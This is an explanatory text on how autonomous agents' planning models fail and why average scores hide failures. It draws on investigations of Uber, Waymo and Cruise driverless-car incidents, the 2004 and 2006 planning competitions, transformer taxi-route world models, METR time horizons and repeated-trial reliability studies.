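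Some agents need no model. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action can behave perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't cover specialised agents. A robot that always goes slowly along one street reveals little about the chance of sliding, because going slowly would be right for a wide range of probabilities.

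In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from trained agents, even though the agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The models' average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act at random. For agents that act at random, the result requires $\delta$ to be below one half.

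These results show that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but they don't show that the agent plans with it. An agent that has to succeed at many long tasks must still learn how the world works, so it needs the same data as an agent with an explicit model. Its errors are also harder to find. If the engineer leaves the slide out of a written model, she can check the list of outcomes and see that it is missing. With an agent of this kind, she would first have to reconstruct the list from the agent's choices.

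## What have investigations of deployed systems found?

In the United States, two federal agencies collect most of the public evidence on failures of driverless cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines their probable causes, but it can't order changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and oversees recalls. Recalling a driverless car usually means updating its software. The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a single fault can force a company to recall all of them.

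The table sorts six failures by the kind of error in the planning model. Investigators don't use these categories, so the middle column is an interpretation of their findings. In the Uber and Cruise cases, the causes in the last column explain more of the failure than the error in the planning model does.

| Failure | Error in the planning model | Causes outside the planning model |
|---|---|---|
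| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Missing possibility: people crossing away from a crossing | Unstable classification; an operator who wasn't watching the road |
| Waymo cars and school buses, 2025 | Wrong predictions and wrong priorities | In one later case, a remote worker's mistake |
| Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Wrong priorities | Failure to recognise closures |
| Waymo car on a flooded road, 2026 | Too weak a response to a danger it had detected | None reported |
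| Waymo car and a traffic officer, 2026 | Probably no lasting record of an instruction | A blocked view |
| Cruise car, San Francisco, 2023 | Pulling over treated as safe | Wrong perception of the collision |

### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

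The car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). To predict where she would go, the software had to classify her. It first classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she wasn't at a crossing. Investigators found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Streetsblog SF, 2019).

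The software identified the woman as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. KPBS (2019) reports that by then it was too late to brake safely. Rappler adds that the system suppressed extreme braking and steering at that point. This restriction can prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, but it relies on the software recognising most real dangers earlier. The gap in the model delayed the warning, and the restriction then prevented the car from braking or steering as hard as it could.

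Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to take over when the software failed. Tempe police found that she had been watching a television programme, and she braked a second after the car hit Herzberg. NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Blaming the operator before the software is reasonable for a test car, because companies test unfinished software expecting its model to have gaps, and she was there to protect other people from them. Uber later made extensive changes to the software, but the public record of the crash doesn't show how the new version performed with other pedestrians away from crossings.

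### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars had a second aim, which was to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, describes how the two came into conflict:

1. The car slowed or stopped for the school bus.
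2. The software predicted what the bus was about to do and calculated that the car might be in its way.
3. The car drove on to clear the way, although the bus was still flashing its lights or had its stop arm out.

The trouble began in August 2025, when a Waymo software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intend to do. The feature that made cars clear the way was older. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting correctly was holding up the bus. The cars had probably always ranked the two aims wrongly, but this did no visible harm until the predictions changed. Similarly, changing only one part of Pineda and Zilberstein's reduced models could make the resulting plans worse.

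Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September 2025. Its engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Its cars had received 12 citations by then but had caused no collisions. The update stopped the software from ranking "clear the way" above "stay still for the school bus". An updated car should wait even if it wrongly predicts that the bus driver wants to move.

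Cars nevertheless continued to pass school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and the police don't cite every violation. They issued no citation in the first known case.

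At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistance worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had stopped correctly, and the immediate error was the worker's. A bystander could not have told this apart from the fault that Waymo had repaired in November.

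The planner could still have treated the answer with more caution. As an invented example, suppose the car had calculated a 95% probability that the signals were active, and remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability should fall to $0.95 \times 0.02 / (0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98)$, or about 28%, which is too high to justify passing a bus that is picking up children. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

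### Closed lanes

Waymo's cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes despite two rounds of corrections.

| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned roadworks in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved its cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks near San Francisco | New limits, followed by a software update from 16 June and a return to freeways from 25 June |
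| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | A California freeway ban on 11 November and a second recall on 19 November |

The account of events up to June comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another filing by Waymo. According to the filing, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. The first is a planning fault and the second is a perception fault, but either can produce the same behaviour.

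Suppose a car can either brake hard behind a slow lorry, with a penalty of 10, or move into the next lane, which is closed. The penalty for entering that lane should be 100 if it is closed and zero if it is open. If the software gives the closure a probability of 100% but a designer has set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 5, the planner chooses the closed lane. It makes the same choice if the penalty is correct but the software gives the closure a probability of only 5%, because the expected penalty is again 5. Correcting the penalty therefore does not help if the software cannot recognise the closure.

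The June update dealt with both faults by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight compared with other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which limits the harm if the first two measures fail. Outside the software, Waymo improved its procedures for identifying planned roadworks and gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

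The counts for October and November come from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's summary of the second recall filing. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) describes two of the incidents that led to the ban. In one, three cars entered roadworks on Highway 101, and in the other, a car tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The June update had also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A police block on an otherwise open road may not have met that condition.

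California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the Highway 101 incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The second recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

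### A flooded road

Perception seems to have worked in another of Waymo's recalls. On 20 April 2026, a car without passengers came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going.

Slowing down is a good response to many uncertain dangers because it gives the car time to collect more information. But if the water is too deep, slowing down only delays the car's entry into it. Suppose the penalty is 10 for stopping, 1 for crossing shallow water, and 1,000 for driving into deep water. Even a 1% chance of deep water raises the expected penalty for driving on to about 11, so the car should stop. The filing doesn't explain why the planner didn't stop the car. The penalty for deep water may have been too low, or the model may not have included an outcome in which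 a slow car loses control.

Waymo's first remedy changed neither of these things, but used weather controls and altered maps to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This can work even if nobody understands the fault, but Waymo has to predict where floods will occur. CBS News reports that the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. This suggests that the restrictions had not been enough. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo still had to describe the final remedy.

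### An officer out of sight

Waymo's other recall of 19 November 2026 followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal. AutoSpies reports that cross traffic then briefly hid the officer and the intersection looked clear. The car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), a shorter account in The Straits Times, also states that something temporarily blocked the view of the officer.

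At this intersection, the planning model's state had to include the officer's instruction even when the car could no longer see it. If officers hold a line of traffic for 30 seconds on average, and the hold is equally likely to end at any moment, the chance that it ends during any given 3 seconds is about 10%. A car that loses sight of the officer for 3 seconds should therefore estimate a chance of about 90% that the instruction is still in force. A planner that builds its state only from the current camera images would have no instruction to obey during that time.

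This is the simplest explanation of the collision, but the software may instead have stored the instruction and then given it too little weight once the road looked clear. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, so there has been little time to see whether the fault will recur.

### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over with her pinned underneath (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

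Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The critical errors concerned the collision, which the software wrongly classified as a side impact, so the car pulled over. Carrier Management (2024) attributes this response to three mistakes about the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own position.

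Pulling over out of traffic would have been sensible if the collision had been a minor side impact, so perception explains more of the failure than planning does. However, the planner apparently treated the classification as certain. Even a small probability that the woman was under the car would have justified waiting, because moving could have killed her, while staying still for a few minutes would have blocked a lane.

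Cruise issued a recall on 7 November 2023 because, according to NHTSA, its collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise had halted its operations after the accident, so there was little driving from which to judge whether the repair worked.

A better planning model might have prevented the dragging but not the company's conduct afterwards, which also had serious consequences. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October partly because, according to the DMV, the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the accident. Koopman (2024) notes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut its workforce by 24%.

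Stopping can also be the wrong choice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), an article on a news-aggregation site, reports that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. One stopped car is usually a nuisance, but dozens that stop at once for the same reason can block streets that firefighters need. A model that treats each stop as an isolated event will underestimate that harm.

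### How failures get into the record

A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Errors that don't end in a crash can easily go unreported, and regulators often learn of them from others. NHTSA began examining how cautious Cruise's cars were around pedestrians after receiving two reports under the order about crashes involving pedestrians. It also found public reports of two cases in which cars had moved towards people in crosswalks. NHTSA's file on the first school-bus investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the reason for opening the investigation.

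The record is therefore biased towards failures that injure people or that somebody films. It is unlikely to include a car that takes a needless detour every day. Autonomous vehicles also get more attention than human drivers. The federal investigation into the school bus incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 is about one autonomous vehicle, although five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

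Outsiders seldom see the software. Waymo left the field "Description of the cause" blank in its filings on school buses, roadworks and flooding, although the first two partly explain the cause elsewhere. None of the filings gives the costs or probabilities that the planner used. Koopman had an unusually full record of the Cruise accident, with a 109-page report by lawyers and an 86-page technical analysis, but the published technical analysis has redactions. Companies also choose what to disclose. According to Fortune, Cruise said in its early contacts with some regulators only that its car had stopped after hitting the woman.

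Later retellings add new errors. In the Head Topics version of the Austin incident, the Waymo car stopped behind the bus and a remote worker confirmed that no children were present. According to the NTSB, the car approached from the opposite direction and the worker answered a question about the bus's signals. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because a worker who overlooks children needs different help from one who misjudges a flashing light.

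Some cases have no finding yet. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The company said the child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The planner may have given too little weight to children it couldn't see, or the car may have driven as carefully as anyone could expect. The accident alone is not evidence for either explanation.

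A list of cases also can't show how often a failure happens. Waymo's filings and the AutoSpies summary give 13 entries into closed freeway lanes in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May 2026, and 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The June update may have helped more than these counts suggest, because Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the first period and its recalled fleet grew from 3,871 vehicles to 4,488 between the two recalls. The rate per freeway mile fell by 15% if the cars drove the same number of freeway miles in both periods, but by more than 70% if they drove three times as many in the second.

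## Why can a high average score hide these failures?

An average over many trials shows how often a system fails, but not where the failures happen or how much harm they do. It also leaves out anything that nobody chose to count. For example, a pavement robot that always goes fast eventually delivers every parcel, so its success rate is 100%, even though it slides into the street at least once on 65% of its deliveries.

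### What an average leaves out

Suppose a robot fails on half of its icy trips, which make up 1% of the total, and on 0.1% of all other trips. If $w_g$ is the share of trips made in situation $g$ and $f_g$ is the failure rate in that situation, the overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_g w_g f_g = 0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.006$$

The robot therefore scores 99.4%. If its owner moves it to a colder city where 10% of trips are icy, its failure rate rises more than eightfold, from 0.6% to 5.1%, although it copes with ice as well as before. An owner who knew the failure rates with and without ice could have predicted this rise, but not from the average score alone.

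An average also doesn't show whether failures are random. An erratic agent with a 90% chance of success at any task scores 90% on average, and so does a predictable agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. If a user gives the erratic agent the same task eight times, it has only a 43% chance of succeeding every time. The predictable agent either succeeds all eight times or fails all eight times.

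The two agents need different precautions. Retrying usually fixes the erratic agent's failures, if the user notices them and they do no lasting damage. Retrying never fixes the predictable agent's failures, but the user can learn which tasks not to give it.

### The planning competitions of 2004 and 2006

FF-Replan, which ignores probabilities and plans again when something unexpected happens, won the 2004 competition with an average of this kind. A server simulated the problems, and each planner had 15 minutes to complete 30 trials of each problem. The organisers measured the share of trials in which the planner reached the goal and the average number of actions it took in those successful trials.

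Yoon and colleagues later published the results for 20 problems and added results for the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan, which had not competed. The table shows totals of their figures.

| Problems from 2004 | Trials | Successes, winning version | Successes, all-outcomes version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with dead ends | 90 | 10 (11%) | 23 (26%) |
| The other 17 | 510 | 404 (79%) | 509 (99.8%) |
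| All 20 | 600 | 414 (69%) | 532 (89%) |

Of the 20 problems, 14 involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes. A planner that dropped a block or drove to the wrong city could correct the mistake. These problems made up most of the total, so a planner could score well without ever avoiding a dead end.

The three problems with dead ends required more care. The first was the exploding blocks world. In the second, a car could take a route with spare tyres or one without. The third was a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which moving two discs at once saved time but was more likely to make the puzzle unsolvable. Out of 30 trials on each problem, the winning version of FF-Replan succeeded in 3, 7 and 0 respectively.

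One rival got its car to the goal in all 30 trials of the tyre problem, but it succeeded in only 20% of all trials because it solved just four of the 20 problems. Ranked by total successes, it would come far below a planner that failed 23 of its 30 trials on the same tyre problem. On the exploding-blocks problem, FF-Replan scored low but still did better than every other planner. None of the others solved it even once, including those that took probabilities into account.

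The 2006 competition had nine types of problem, with 15 of each. FF-Replan did not enter, but Yoon and colleagues ran it on the problems afterwards. The all-outcomes version beat the official winner, a planner called FPG, reaching the goal in 77% of trials compared with FPG's 54%. The version that had won in 2004 reached the goal in only 41% of trials and never succeeded on three of the five problem types with dead ends.

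Some of these results looked too good. On exploding blocks, the all-outcomes version succeeded in 17% of trials in 2004 and 52% in 2006. Yoon and colleagues found that the 2006 problems were much easier, since a planner that ignored explosions could often solve them. On the tyre problems, where the planner succeeded in 82% of trials, many maps did not require a careful choice of route. On maps that did, the planner appeared to have succeeded by luck, without getting a flat.

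Yoon and colleagues concluded that most of the competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. This admission is credible because they had written FF-Replan and one of them had helped run the 2006 competition. They suggested that organisers test problems with a replanner while designing them, to make sure that it does badly on some.

The average number of actions can also mislead. It covers only successful trials, so a planner can improve its average by failing on every problem that needs a long plan. The average is more informative when two planners solve nearly the same problems. On the ordinary block-stacking problems of 2006, a planner called FOALP succeeded in every trial with an average of 37 actions, while FF-Replan succeeded in 86% of trials with an average of 73.

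The competition score was still useful because it reflected whether a planner could produce a plan in time. Many planners that reasoned about probabilities were too slow for the larger problems. Pineda and Zilberstein report that FF-Replan's surprising success led to much research into its strengths and weaknesses. One later planner, RFF, extends its plan to more states until the chance of reaching a state without a planned action falls below a chosen limit.

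### Correct turns on an impossible map

The competition scores were misleadingly high because too few of the problems were hard. Testing each step separately can also make a system look better than it is. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They converted taxi journeys in Manhattan into sequences of compass directions and trained the networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and one from random routes.

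All three predicted a legal turn almost 100% of the time. For complete routes between two intersections, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases. Vafa and colleagues then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one from which the taxi could still reach its destination. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

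| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A likely reason for the collapse is that the first two networks were trained only on efficient journeys, so a taxi forced off its route was in an unfamiliar situation. The one-step score could not show this weakness because it was also measured on efficient journeys.

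Vafa and colleagues use a game to explain why one-step scores can be uninformative. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. A tester has to look at longer sequences of moves to find out whether a program keeps track of the board.

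Vafa and colleagues therefore compared pairs of journeys that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The same continuations are possible for both journeys, however they began. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random wanderings scored 0.50. When they reconstructed a street map from the second network's routes, it contained impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. Adding random errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so random errors do not explain the result.

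The more recent *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) disputes what was wrong inside this network. It reports that the network's internal signals contained an accurate map of Manhattan. From these signals, 99.6% of intersections could be identified with at least 90% accuracy. On long journeys, however, the signal for the taxi's current position became weak, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. The network then chose illegal turns that would have been legal elsewhere. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of these turns.

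The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These states made up 0.1% of all states in journeys like the training data, but 5.4% in the harder test. They therefore had almost no weight in an average over typical journeys, as with the icy trips.

If Beckmann and colleagues are right, the repair should stop the network from losing its place rather than give it a new map. But they analysed in detail only the network trained on random wanderings, which coped best with detours, so the other two may not have had an accurate map. Under either explanation, the one-step score hid a real fault, which is why other researchers now use the taxi data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tests a new training method on this data because it exposes broken routes that next-step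 predictions hide.

### How long a task can an agent complete reliably?

Evaluators also usually measure AI agents by averaging over tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this success rate is an average over both different tasks and repeated attempts at the same task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

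The horizon is much shorter when users need more reliability. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 6 minutes. METR calculates horizons by fitting a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. Such a curve through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% would reach 99% at about 4 minutes.

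That last figure is only an illustration. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the curve fits poorly for short tasks. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI systems.

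Estimates of long time horizons are also uncertain. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability.

The tasks may also be unusually forgiving. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them punish mistakes. The blocks problems of 2004 were similar, since a planner could pick up whatever it had dropped. An agent's horizon on such tasks is weak evidence of how it would perform in work where one wrong command deletes a customer's records.

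*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's newer measurements. The new collection includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve at tasks that a program can check. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. A high average on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well models do work that requires this kind of judgement.

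The gap between occasional and reliable success may widen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on easily checked programming tasks would reach years or even decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data on its own research work already show slower progress than benchmarks do, with the 80% horizon growing far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's work differs from METR's tasks in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from reliability.

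### Running the same task again

A tester can separate erratic agents from predictable ones by repeating each task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. There were 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. (The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but 24 of them contained errors.)

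To measure how consistent the outcomes were, they calculated

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeeded. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Over many attempts, the erratic agent with a 90% success rate would get 0.64 and the predictable one would get 1. An agent that failed at everything would also get 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

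Consistency was low for all the models. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt, even though Rabanser and colleagues had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This may be because a larger model can approach a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested the models under changed conditions. Most handled simulated technical faults well, such as a tool that failed to respond, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on the general-assistant tasks they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

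Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the combined reliability score improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general-assistant tasks. This evidence comes from two benchmarks with one agent set-up for each, and other set-ups could give different results. There are only 26 customer-service tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by almost 4 percentage points.

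The combined reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agents' confidence. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left safety out of it because, if an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%, averaging its safety with other qualities would hide the danger. They reported rule violations separately and found fewer in the newest models, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

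They argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on who checks its work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can benefit from an assistant that is right 90% of the time. An agent with the same accuracy may be unacceptable if it issues refunds without supervision.

### Crash rates and recurring faults

In Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million miles, its cars had significantly fewer injury crashes. Yet most of the faults behind its recalls would hardly affect the crash rate. The school-bus fault had caused no collisions before the first update, so the rate was the same as if the cars had waited for the bus every time. The comparison also counts only surface streets, so it excludes every case in which a car entered a closed freeway lane.

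Even a fault that injured people could be hard to see in the total. At the 2013 American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 209 injuries over Waymo's distance. A hypothetical fleet that caused 40 would have 81% fewer. If a fault in how it drove around school buses injured five children, the total would rise to 45, still 78% below the human figure. The crash rate would barely reveal the fault, even though the company could repair it and children would bear almost all of its risk.

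Combining software versions hides faults further. If the school-bus fault had caused crashes before the update, the comparison would have averaged them over miles driven with other versions too. To measure the fault directly, an investigator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many they passed.

The school-bus incidents do not make the crash rate wrong, and fewer injuries are still a real benefit. But a low crash rate is not evidence that the cars stop for school buses.

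### What averages are good for

When all failures are equally harmful, the average measures the total harm. In the original city, the robot that struggles on ice fails about 60 times in 10,000 trips, while a steadier robot that fails on 1% of trips in any weather fails 100 times. Someone who looked only at each robot's worst situation would choose the steadier one, which fails about 40 more times.

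The steadier robot fails less often overall when more than 1.8% of trips are icy. In the colder city, where 10% of trips are icy, it still fails 100 times in 10,000 trips, while the other robot fails 509 times. The steadier robot could also be the better choice in the original city if failures on ice did much more damage than other failures.

Separate scores also require more data. Measuring the first robot's overall failure rate to within half a percentage point takes about 900 trips. Measuring its failure rate on ice to within 10 percentage points takes 96 icy trips. If 1% of trips are icy, the tester has to record about 9,600 trips to get that many.

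Dividing the data into many groups also creates false alarms. Suppose a tester checks 20 kinds of situation with a test that wrongly reports a problem 5% of the time. If the tests are independent and the robot performs equally well in all 20 situations, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look abnormal.

A tester can reduce the amount of data needed by running 96 trips on prepared ice, instead of waiting for cold weather, and measuring the remaining trips separately. She can then combine the two failure rates using the share of icy trips in each city, as in the formula for $F$, and publish both rates alongside the total. But she can do this only for situations she has thought of. If nobody thinks to test the robot with a child holding on to it, for example, those failures will have no separate score, and the average may not include them either.
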